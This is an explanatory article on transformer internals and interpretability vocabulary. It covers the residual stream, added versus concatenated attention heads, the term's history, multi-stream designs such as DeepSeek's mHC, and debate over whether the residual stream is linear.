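# Residual stream, virtual weights, QK and OV circuits, and induction heads: the terms used to describe the inside of a transformer

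## How a transformer computes, and the 2021 paper that renamed its parts

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, and most large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with an encoder for the source text and a decoder for the output, which suited translation. Language models such as GPT-3 keep only the decoder. Given a stretch of text, they compute the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next.

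The arithmetic of a transformer is public and fairly simple, but it is much harder to tell what that arithmetic accomplishes once training has filled it with millions or billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. In December 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which rewrote the transformer's equations for this purpose and named the pieces: residual stream, virtual weights, QK circuit, OV circuit and induction head. Interpretability researchers now use these terms routinely. All of them depend on one particular way of writing out the calculation, so the calculation comes first.

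### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network from text to prediction. If the text is "The ship left the", a tokenizer first splits it into four tokens. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a vocabulary that typically has about 50,000 entries. The model then looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix, $W_E$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. The result is four vectors of $d_{model}$ numbers each.

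From here to the end of the pass, the model keeps one vector of this length at every token position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues named this vector the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the vector by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a new vector. Layers come in pairs called blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. GPT-3 has 96 blocks.

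Only the attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices of its own. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head first computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

These are short vectors, of length $d_{head}$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, is a score for how much position $i$ should draw from position $j$. (Elhage and colleagues leave the divisor out of their formulas, which is harmless, since $W_Q$ can absorb a constant.) A mask rules out every position later than $i$, because a model that could look ahead would have nothing to predict. The softmax function then turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to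 one, and the table of these weights, $A$, is the head's attention pattern. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and projects the average back up to full length:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i.$$

If the attention pattern for position 4 puts a weight of 0.9 on position 2 and 0.1 on position 1, then $r_4 = 0.9v_2 + 0.1v_1$. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector already at each position.

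The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that usually makes it four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix to return to length $d_{model}$, and adds the result to the original vector. The numbers in the longer vector are the layer's neurons.

Most current models rescale the vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation. The dot products above don't depend on word order, so position information has to be added separately. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the start, while the models in the 2021 paper add one only when computing queries and keys, so it never enters the running vector.

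After the last block, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The logits at position 4 are the model's prediction for the token at position 5. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

The table gives the notation and the typical sizes for the small models. Elhage and colleagues typically gave these models 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, so their vectors have 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. One larger model in the paper has 32 heads of 128 dimensions each.

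| Symbol | Meaning | Size in the typical small model |
|---|---|---|
| $d_{model}$ | length of the vector at each position | 768 |
| $d_{head}$ | length of a head's queries, keys and values | 64 |
| $W_E$ | embedding, from tokens to vectors | 768 × about 50,000 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | query, key and value weights of one head | 64 × 768 each |
| $W_O$ | output weights of one head | 768 × 64 |
| $W_U$ | unembedding, from vectors to logits | about 50,000 × 768 |

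A superscript identifies the head when needed, as in $W_O^h$. Vectors here are columns, with matrices on their left. Many papers use row vectors with matrices on the right, so the same product can appear in the opposite order. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) warn in *Formulation*, their notes for an interpretability course, that mathematicians find the row convention confusing.

### Concatenated heads and added heads

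In the account above, each head has its own output matrix and adds its own result. Most descriptions still follow Vaswani and colleagues, who instead stacked the result vectors of all the heads into one long vector and multiplied it by a single output matrix for the whole layer. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), for example, presents the heads' outputs side by side, with a final matrix that "mixes the heads' contributions".

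On that description the heads look like stages in a joint computation, and it seems a mistake to ask what any one of them contributes to the output. But the two accounts are the same calculation. Let a layer have 12 heads with results $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$, each of length 64, so that the stacked vector has length 768. The layer's output matrix is then 768 × 768. Cut it into 12 vertical blocks of 64 columns and call them $W_O^1, \dots, W_O^{12}$. By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks,

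$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots + W_O^{12} r^{12}.$$

The first 64 columns of the output matrix multiply only the first head's result, the next 64 only the second head's, and so on. A small example has two heads with one-dimensional results, 3 and 5, and an output matrix with columns (1, 0) and (2, 4). Stacking the results and then multiplying by the matrix gives (1·3 + 2·5, 0·3 + 4·5) = (13, 20). Multiplying each result by its own column gives (3, 0) and (10, 20), which also add up to (13, 20). The output matrix therefore combines the heads only by adding their contributions, and no head's result changes what the matrix does to another's.

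Software uses the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used the added form two years before the Anthropic paper. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, they wrote attention as a sum over heads and noted in a footnote that this was equivalent to the stacked form. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) sets the two forms equal in a single equation, and *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives one from the other in a short appendix. Loftus and colleagues give their students the equivalence as a discussion question.

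### The aims and limits of the 2021 paper

Elhage and colleagues compared their project to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary. The Distill Circuits thread, an earlier series of articles, had attempted this for InceptionV1, an image classifier, but nobody had made a comparable attempt on language models. The motive was safety. People keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large models years after training, and a readable account of the mechanism might help them explain such behaviour or even anticipate it.

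The same computation can be written in many equivalent ways, and the standard way reflects what runs fast on hardware. Elhage and colleagues expected a different form to be easiest for a person to understand. So they wrote equations that they said would be horribly inefficient to run, such as ones that multiply $W_O$ and $W_V$ into a single 768 × 768 matrix.

Elhage and colleagues also started with very small models, which have zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They called leaving out the MLP layers a very substantive change. Excluding the embeddings, and in the notation above, the four matrices of all the heads in an attention layer contain $4\,d_{model}^2$ parameters, while an MLP layer of the usual width contains $8\,d_{model}^2$. MLP layers therefore account for two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which matches the figure in the paper. They left these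 layers out partly because attention heads had no counterpart in the earlier work on vision and needed a new treatment, and partly because they had made far less progress on MLP neurons. They called the omission a major weakness. They also expected their methods to reach less than the remaining third of a real model, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

They regarded two other omissions as superficial. The equations leave out biases, the constant vectors that most layers add to their results, because a model can reproduce any bias by keeping one coordinate fixed at one and folding the constant into the weights. The equations also leave out layer normalisation, most of which can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, though a scaling factor that varies with the input remains. The trained models in the experiments did use layer normalisation every time a layer read from the running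 vector, so the equations idealise that step.

With these restrictions, Elhage and colleagues could give a fairly full account of how their small models work, including the two-layer mechanism they named the induction head. They left large models to a later paper but reported that they had already seen similar heads in them.

### What was already known

Elhage and colleagues wrote that most of their mathematical observations "aren't in themselves novel". When they could not find an observation in print, they assumed that researchers who thought hard about transformers already knew it. The contribution they claimed was applying this way of thinking to reverse engineering.

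*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* singles out one predecessor, *Attention is not all you need* by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), which appeared nine months earlier. Dong and colleagues also began by rewriting the concatenated heads as a sum. They multiplied each head's query and key weights into one matrix and its value and output weights into another, then substituted each layer's formula into the next. The output of a stack of attention layers then becomes a sum with one term for every path through the network. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or bypasses the layer through the skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths pass through exactly $l$ heads. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has one path that bypasses both layers, 24 that pass through one head and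 144 that pass through two.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this is the structure they had found for the logits of their own models. Dong and colleagues used it to prove a theorem about what attention can express: without skip connections and MLP layers, adding layers makes the vectors at all positions converge extremely fast to a single vector. They were not interested in what any particular path does in a trained model, which was the Anthropic group's whole interest. Loftus and colleagues credit the Anthropic paper with introducing the QK and OV circuits, which is right about the names and the use, but the matrix products themselves were already in print.

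A second predecessor was *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It described a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies the vectors that GPT-2 holds between its layers by the unembedding matrix, as if the network had stopped early. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the middle layers often yielded sensible guesses at the next token, which later layers refined. Both the logit lens and the 2021 paper use the fact that every layer adds to the same vector. But Elhage and colleagues concluded that this running vector was the wrong thing to study because it is a sum of many contributions. They preferred to separate the contributions and trace each one through the weights to the logits.

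The Anthropic group also placed its work in a line of research on attention heads that began by visualising attention patterns and later matched particular heads with grammatical relations. Much of that research studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The group said its goal was different, because it wanted to explain the whole path from input tokens to output logits, while the earlier studies described where heads attend. It also cited a paper by Noam Shazeer and others, which had written multi-headed attention as a compact tensor expression, as another forerunner of its notation.

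### Algebra and evidence

Much of the mathematics behind this vocabulary is old, and none of it is in dispute. Some statements that use these terms follow from rearranging the formulas, so they hold for every transformer of the given design, including one with random weights. The open questions are about other statements, which describe what training tends to produce and which only measurement can support. Because both kinds of statement use the same terms, it is easy to mistake a claim that needs evidence for one that the algebra proves.

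An attention layer's output equals the sum of its heads' outputs, but this block-matrix identity does not establish how much any head matters. Michel and colleagues tested that on a translation model with 96 heads in its encoder, removing them one at a time by setting the head's term in the sum to zero. Only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. Yet when they cut the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder down to its single best head, the model lost more than 13 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation, from a starting value of 36. Neither result follows from the identity, which holds in both cases. The identity also does not guarantee that the effects of removing two heads will add up, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their input.

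The logit lens shows the same gap. Any vector of length $d_{model}$ can be multiplied by $W_U$, but whether the result is meaningful halfway through a network depends on the network. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one can imagine a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, so that the intermediate readings are gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for two other language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

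The smallest transformer in the 2021 paper has no layers. It looks up a token's vector and immediately converts it to logits, so its entire behaviour is the matrix product $W_U W_E$. Its prediction therefore depends only on the current token, and the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token. The same product is also a term in the equations of every larger transformer, but algebra alone can't establish what it does there. Elhage and colleagues report only that it often seems to hold pairs that general rules of grammar would miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

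Describing attention heads as added rather than concatenated loses nothing, because the two forms are mathematically equivalent. But preferring the added form also assumes that it divides the model into parts a person can understand. Elhage and colleagues had evidence for this in attention-only models of one or two layers. For models with MLP layers, they had a few promising circuits and expected the same to be true.

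## The residual stream: the running sum that every layer reads and adds to

The residual stream at a token position is the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. Count each attention layer and each MLP layer as one step. If $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $f_m$ is the vector that step $m$ adds, then

$$x^{(m)} = x^{(m-1)} + f_m = x^{(0)} + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m.$$

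The model computes the middle expression. Substituting the earlier steps into it gives the expression on the right, which is why the vector counts as a sum. Each $f_m$ depends on what its layer read, so changing an early term would change the later ones. But once a forward pass has fixed the values of the terms, they add up to the vector.

Suppose a model has vectors of three numbers, one attention head and one MLP layer. At some position the embedding is (1, 0, 0), the head adds (0, 2, 0) and the MLP layer adds (−1, 0, 1), so the stream ends at (0, 2, 1). Each candidate for the next token has a row in $W_U$, called its unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the stream. If the row is (1, 1, 2), the logit is 0·1 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Taking the dot product of the row with each of the three parts separately and adding the results gives the same total, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

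| Part | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Attention head | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Residual stream at the end | (0, 2, 1) | 4 |

The MLP layer added −1 to the first coordinate, which cancelled the embedding's 1 and left the coordinate at zero. In the table, the embedding's contribution is still 1, because the −1 is counted as part of the MLP layer's contribution. These contributions therefore break down the sum for a single run, but they don't predict what would happen if a component were removed.

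This way of splitting a prediction is basic to the field. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, derives both the logit lens and several methods of causal analysis from it. The split can also be much finer than whole layers. In the tutorial series *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick treats each vector that a head could bring over from an earlier token as a separate term, which gives about 8 million terms for an input of 8,192 tokens to Llama 3 8B. He doubts that most of them mean anything individually.

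Layer normalisation slightly complicates this description. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by a number that depends on the whole stream. If that number is 2, the logit in the example becomes 2 and the three contributions become 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the logit can still be split into contributions if one treats the divisor as fixed. In most current models, each layer normalises the copy of the stream that it reads and adds its output to the original, as in the update formulas in Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), *From Detection to Refusal*. The normalisation steps between layers therefore don't interrupt the stream in these models, although McCormick describes them as doing so. The 2017 transformer normalised the vector after every addition, so its running vector is not a plain sum and fits the definition only loosely.

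### Embedding, hidden state, skip connection and residual

Papers on transformers often call the running vector an "embedding" at every depth, not just at the start. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" for two reasons. The term highlights that layers add to the vector, which they considered important. Also, "embedding" suggests that the vector represents the token at that position, whereas they believed that part of the vector is often used for information about other tokens. At the last position of "The ship left the", for example, part of the vector may hold information about "ship".

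"Hidden state" is closer in meaning to "residual stream". After any given layer, the two are the same list of numbers. But "hidden state", the older term, also applies to networks whose layers replace the vector instead of adding to it. "Residual stream" can also mean the whole pathway from embedding to unembedding. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for finding and editing stored facts, therefore distinguishes the residual stream from the "residual stream vector" at one point along it. Even "the residual stream at layer 12" is ambiguous, because each block adds to the stream twice. Chu and colleagues use different symbols for its value after the attention layer and after the MLP layer.

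Each skip connection goes around one layer, and the skip connections joined end to end form the path of the residual stream.

The word "residual" is confusing here. It comes from residual networks, or ResNets, a 2015 design for image recognition. In the formula $x_n = x_{n-1} + F(x_{n-1})$, the residual is the update $F(x_{n-1})$, because the layer learns only the difference between its input and the desired output. The residual stream runs along the path that bypasses this update, so "residual" describes the update rather than the stream. The input passes through whole and the layer adds an adjustment, but McCormick long took the diagrams to mean that a small residue of the input was mixed back into each layer's output, because outside machine learning a residual is what remains after a subtraction. He thinks "stream" corrects this impression. I think it mostly does, if the phrase is read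 as a stream of accumulated residuals, although the sum also includes the embedding, which is not a residual of anything.

### The phrase before 2021

The phrase "residual stream" is at least five years older than the Anthropic paper. *Resnet in Resnet* (Targ, Almeida and Lyman, 2016) described an image classifier with two parallel pathways, a "residual stream" with skip connections and a "transient stream" without them. That residual stream is not a pure sum, because each block applies a nonlinear function after the addition.

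Eight months later, Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues (2016) used the term in a sense closer to today's in *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes*. Their network labels every pixel of a street scene using two pathways. One repeatedly shrinks the image to recognise objects, and the other, the residual stream, stays at full resolution to track where the edges are. They wrote that the network computes the features on this stream "by adding successive residuals", and unrolled the update into a starting value plus a sum, as in the formula above.

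In both papers, the phrase distinguishes one pathway from another in the same network. Elhage and colleagues applied it to a network with only one such pathway and centred their description on that pathway. They traced the design to highway networks and LSTMs, two earlier architectures from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, but didn't explain where the phrase came from. They also noted that ResNets differ by applying nonlinear functions either on the stream itself or wherever a layer accesses it. The term has since returned to vision. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) applies it to an image classifier and speculates that vision and language models may update features in similar ways.

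### A channel with limited room

Elhage and colleagues think of the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a layer can affect a later layer at the same position only by adding something that the later layer reads.

The residual stream can carry several messages at once because layers can use different subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions in the larger space, such as all the vectors that are zero everywhere except in the second and third coordinates (in a trained model the directions usually lie at an angle to the axes). If one head writes only in those two coordinates and a later head reads only the first, the later head receives nothing from the earlier one. Each head writes to a subspace of at most 64 or 128 dimensions, so any two heads can easily use separate subspaces in a stream of several hundred dimensions, but there isn't enough room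 for every head to have its own. A stream of 768 dimensions has room for only 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions without overlap, and a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads.

Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, the embedding and unembedding matrices were both concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The two matrices shared some of these dimensions but not all. Layers can use the rest of the stream's dimensions to pass information to each other.

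Even so, demand for room in the stream looks very high. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, with four neurons per dimension in each MLP layer, the earlier layers contain 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again. If the stream has 768 dimensions, 76,800 neurons have written to it by then. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers must somehow communicate in superposition, meaning that the stream stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. They expected such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret, which was a major reason they focused on the weights. The ratio of 100 overstates the demand for any one token, because many neurons will be close to zero and need no room.

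If space in the stream is scarce, a model could benefit from deleting information it no longer needs. Elhage and colleagues reported "hints" of this. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so a neuron that detects a certain direction in the stream then subtracts that direction. The MLP layer in the worked example does this to the first coordinate. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$, so they read certain directions and write back the negative. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would make their role more specific than freeing space.

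Targ and colleagues argued in 2016 that layers should find it hard to learn to delete information from the residual stream. The case for skip connections was that layers struggle to learn to copy their input unchanged, and deletion requires learning the exact negative of that copy. The researchers therefore added a transient stream, where information disappears unless a layer passes it on. Their wide 18-layer network reached 94.99% accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, against 93.95% for a comparable ResNet. This one-point gain is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it, because adding this stream changes more than the ease of deletion.

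### Does information persist until a layer deletes it?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that "once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it." This is partly a matter of algebra, since every $f_m$ remains a term in the sum at all later depths, whatever the other layers do. But a later layer reads only the total, not the separate terms. In the worked example, (1, 0, 0) is still one of the terms at the end, but it can't be detected from the total, (0, 2, 1), so whether information remains usable is an empirical question.

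A layer's output can also be obscured without being actively deleted. Another layer may write something unrelated into the same subspace, which is likely when 144 heads share a stream with room for only 12 to write without overlapping. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the stream's growth causes a further problem. In models that normalise only what a layer reads, the stream gets longer with depth, so any one layer's output makes up a smaller share of it. The team behind the Kimi language models calls this dilution. If each of 100 steps added a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the stream would end with length 10, and normalising it to length 1 would shrink each contribution to one tenth. Dilution is weaker than deletion because a later layer with large enough weights can still pick out a small component.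 Still, "persists" overstates how well an early layer's output survives in a deep model.

Chu and colleagues make a stronger version of this claim. They write that any signal a component introduces "is preserved and propagated to all downstream layers", because components add to a shared stream. This reasoning shows that the added term persists, but not that its information stays usable. Their experiments concern how language models refuse harmful requests. They identified early attention heads that respond to harmful words, later MLP neurons that push towards refusal, and heads that write the refusal itself. When they zeroed up to 5% of the attention heads, starting with those most responsive to harm, the refusal heads contributed less. They compared this with removing the same number of heads at random. Zeroing the neurons had an even larger effect.

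This is good evidence that early writes affect late components. It fits a relay, in which neurons in between read the early signal and write a new one, at least as well as it fits passive storage. A direct test of persistence would follow a single component's output through the later layers and measure how accurately a simple classifier could recover it at each depth. Chu and colleagues did not run this test. The 2021 sentence is safe as a statement about terms in a sum, but for now it is only a reasonable working assumption about information.

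### Matrices and parallel streams

If the stream is short of room, widening it should help. But in an ordinary transformer, this adds many parameters and much computation, because every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it has to grow too. In *Residual Matrix Transformers*, Mak and Flanigan (2025) calculated that doubling the width of a model shaped like the medium-sized GPT-2 would double its parameters and increase its computation by about 94%.

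One design replaces the vector at each position with a matrix. A component stores a vector by multiplying it by a short key and adding the resulting matrix to the running sum. Storing (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) adds 3 and 5 to the first row, and storing (2, 2) under (0, 1) adds 2 and 2 to the second. Multiplying the matrix by the key (1, 0) then returns (3, 5). If the keys are not at right angles, reading with one of them returns a mixture of the stored vectors, so crowding is still possible. In this design, doubling the size of the stream adds less than 1% to parameters and computation.

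Mak and Flanigan gave their models streams 2.5 to 4 times as large as those of matching transformers. Their version needed 25% fewer parameters, 41% fewer tokens and 58% less computation to reach the same training loss as a 405-million-parameter transformer, though it took 4% longer in clock time. Larger streams also did better when they varied only the stream's size, which is fairly direct evidence that space in the stream is scarce. They lacked the resources to test beyond 405 million parameters. The definition of the residual stream still applies to this design, because each layer adds to a running total, which here is a matrix.

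Hyper-connections, which Zhu and others introduced in 2024, are harder to accommodate. They keep $n$ parallel streams of length $d$ at each position, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$. The layers themselves stay the same size. In the notation of DeepSeek's 2026 model report, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $A_l$ holds $n$ weights that combine the streams into one input for layer $l$, $C_l$ holds $n$ weights that distribute the layer's output $F_l$ among the streams, and $B_l$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that mixes the streams. All three depend partly on the current token. *go-mHC* (2026) notes that the streams start as copies of the same input and that a single stream with all weights set to one is the ordinary residual connection.

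The matrix $B_l$ breaks the definition because a layer's output no longer stays in the total unchanged. Every later mixing matrix multiplies it. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, showed that this also destabilises training. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the accumulated product of mixing matrices amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000.

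Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one. Suppose there are two streams and each step keeps 90% of a stream in place while moving 10% to the other. A layer that writes a vector only to the first stream starts with shares of 1 and 0. These become 0.9 and 0.1 after one step, then 0.82 and 0.18, and they approach one half each. The vector spreads out, but its total across the streams stays the same. As a result the average of the streams, $\bar{x}$, follows a familiar rule:

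$$\bar{x}_{l+1} = \bar{x}_l + \bar{c}_l\, F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $\bar{c}_l$ is the average of the weights in $C_l$. So a running sum in the 2021 sense still exists inside an mHC model. The layers don't read it, though. Each one reads its own weighted combination of the streams. *Chimera* (2026), which describes models for generating images, goes a step further and removes the mixing altogether, so that each stream becomes a running sum with its own weights.

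### Attention over earlier layers

The Kimi team's answer to dilution departs further from the definition. Its Attention Residuals let each layer choose how much of each earlier output to use. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and add up to one. The weights come from a softmax, as in an attention pattern, except that they range over depth instead of position. Each layer has a learned query, which the model compares with the normalised outputs of the earlier layers.

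Applying this to the three vectors of the worked example with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.5(1, 0, 0) + 0.4(0, 2, 0) + 0.1(−1, 0, 1) = (0.4, 0.8, 0.1). The MLP layer had erased the first coordinate from the ordinary sum, but here it is 0.4 because this layer gives the MLP layer's output little weight. In such a model, no layer can delete information for all later layers. No single running vector passes from layer to layer either, so the input to layer 10 is not the input to layer 9 plus an update.

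*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. The block version uses less memory because it adds outputs together within a group of layers and applies the learned weights only to the embedding, the sums of the completed groups and the partial sum of the current group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses this version, with each group spanning four transformer blocks. In this model, the residual stream is an ordinary running sum only within each group, and each layer's input is a weighted mixture of sums.

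### What the term refers to in DeepSeek-V4

The clearest production case is DeepSeek's own V4 series. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that both models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion, use mHC with four streams. V4-Pro therefore holds 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers at each token position, although each layer still takes an input of 7,168. DeepSeek has released the weights, so outsiders can check how the models use the streams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not published the architectures of their leading models, so it is unclear whether those have one stream or several.

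In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a typical layer in V4-Flash reads from and writes to about two of the four streams, and that which stream dominates changes with depth. In the first 22 of the 43 layers, the attention and MLP layers mostly read from the first two streams, and in the rest they mostly read from the other two. At 38% of the places the researchers measured, a layer read most from one stream and wrote most to another.

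The mixing between streams also varies with depth. Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices with the identity matrix, which carries each stream forward separately, and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error. Perplexity rose by only 1.9% when they did this in the last 21 layers, but by 41% in the first 22. Unlike the early layers, the late layers thus come close to the 2021 picture, in which whatever a layer adds to a stream stays there, although training did not require this. Because the model was not retrained after the replacements, the 41% measures how much this model relies on early mixing. A model trained without early mixing might still perform well enough.

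"The residual stream" of V4-Flash could mean several things. DeepSeek's report uses the term for the entire array, which it describes as one wider stream. Zhao and colleagues speak of four residual streams within a residual pathway. Someone applying the logit lens might prefer to use it for the weighted combination that a layer reads, or for the average that behaves as a running sum. The choice matters because the streams hold different things. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between two of them is about 0.4 (1 would mean they point in the same direction).

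*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. The additive decomposition, at least, can be extended simply by multiplying each layer's output by the mixing matrices that come after it. Those matrices depend on the token, so normally one could not trace such a path from the weights alone. But when Zhao and colleagues fixed each early mixing matrix at its average value, perplexity rose by only 0.2%, so for V4-Flash one could treat the mixing as constant and lose very little.

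## In what sense the residual stream is linear

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure". Later papers use looser versions of this phrase. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), for example, describes the stream as "updated linearly" after each layer. A function $f$ is linear if $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$ and $f(ca) = c\,f(a)$. Linear functions are easy to analyze because one can work out the response to each piece of the input separately and add up the results. A whole transformer is not linear. If it were, its stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix.

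"The residual stream is linear" can stand for at least four different statements:

| Statement | True by construction? |
|---|---|
| The stream is the sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs. | Yes, if no layer normalises the stream itself |
| Each layer begins by applying a linear map to the stream. | Yes, apart from layer normalisation |
| The final logits are a linear function of the final stream. | Yes, apart from the final normalisation |
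| A change made early carries through linearly to later layers. | No |

The effect of an early change to the residual stream may not be proportional to the size of the change. This matters most for interventions such as steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream partway through a run to change the model's behaviour. Suppose the stream is a single number $x$, and a layer adds $\max(0, x-1)$ to it. If the stream starts at 0, it ends at 0. If a researcher first adds 1, it ends at 1, but if the researcher adds 2 instead, it ends at 3. Doubling the intervention triples its effect, even though the layer only adds to the stream.

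### Hewitt's objection

John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream is not linear with respect to anything that helps researchers much. Linearity is only defined with respect to some input, so he first asks which input is meant. He accepts that the stream is linear with respect to the layer outputs, because it is their sum. If the outputs are the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$, the stream is $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Hewitt leaves the embedding out of this sum, but it can be included as one more column.

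He then considers what happens when someone adds a vector $v$ after layer $q$. Every later layer now reads a different vector, so it also adds a different vector. The later stream becomes $\mathcal{H}'\mathbf{1} + v$, where $\mathcal{H}'$ has new columns for the layers after $q$. These columns depend on $v$ nonlinearly, mostly because of the MLP layers and the normalisation, and in general the only way to find them is to run the model again. This kind of linearity would be useful only if the later stream were $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or at least $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$ plus some simple function of $v$.

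Hewitt also points out that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense. Each layer of such a network replaces the vector, so the current vector is a weighted sum of layer outputs in which the latest output has weight one and every earlier output has weight zero. If that were enough to make a network "deeply linear", the phrase would apply to every layered network and would not distinguish transformers from the others.

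Hewitt makes a similar point about reading and writing. Each layer starts with a matrix multiplication, but a function that starts with a linear step can still be arbitrarily nonlinear. He concludes that the architecture gives no reason in advance to trust the logit lens or steering vectors, and that these methods must be justified by their experimental results. He suspects that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions on which additive interventions work well, but he thinks this still has to be demonstrated.

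His case is weaker where he claims that an MLP layer's contribution is not linear even in the activations of its own neurons. This claim relies on his formula, which normalises the layer's output before adding it to the stream, whereas most current models normalise only the input. In those models, the contribution is exactly a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus a constant bias if the layer has one.

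### What additivity still allows

The comparison with networks that lack residual connections correctly shows that both kinds of network are linear in Hewitt's empty sense, but it omits a difference in the weights. In a 100-layer network without residual connections, the first 99 outputs have weight zero in the final vector, so splitting the logits by layer would attribute everything to the last layer. In a transformer, all 100 outputs have weight one, so each makes its own contribution to the logits, and the split is informative about the early layers too.

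Path expansion extends this decomposition to routes through several layers. Take an attention-only model and hold its attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values they had in one run. Each layer then becomes a linear map that adds something to its input. If two layers add $L_1x$ and $L_2x$ to an input $x$, together they apply

$$(1 + L_2)(1 + L_1) = 1 + L_1 + L_2 + L_2L_1.$$

In the expansion $(1+L_2)(1+L_1) = 1 + L_1 + L_2 + L_2L_1$, the four terms are the path that bypasses both layers, the two paths that pass through one layer, and the path that passes through both. With $L_1 = 2$ and $L_2 = 3$, the left side is 4 × 3 = 12 and the right side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Without residual connections, only $L_2L_1$ would remain. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are held fixed, an early change carries through linearly, because adding $v$ to the input changes the output by exactly $(1+L_2)(1+L_1)v$.

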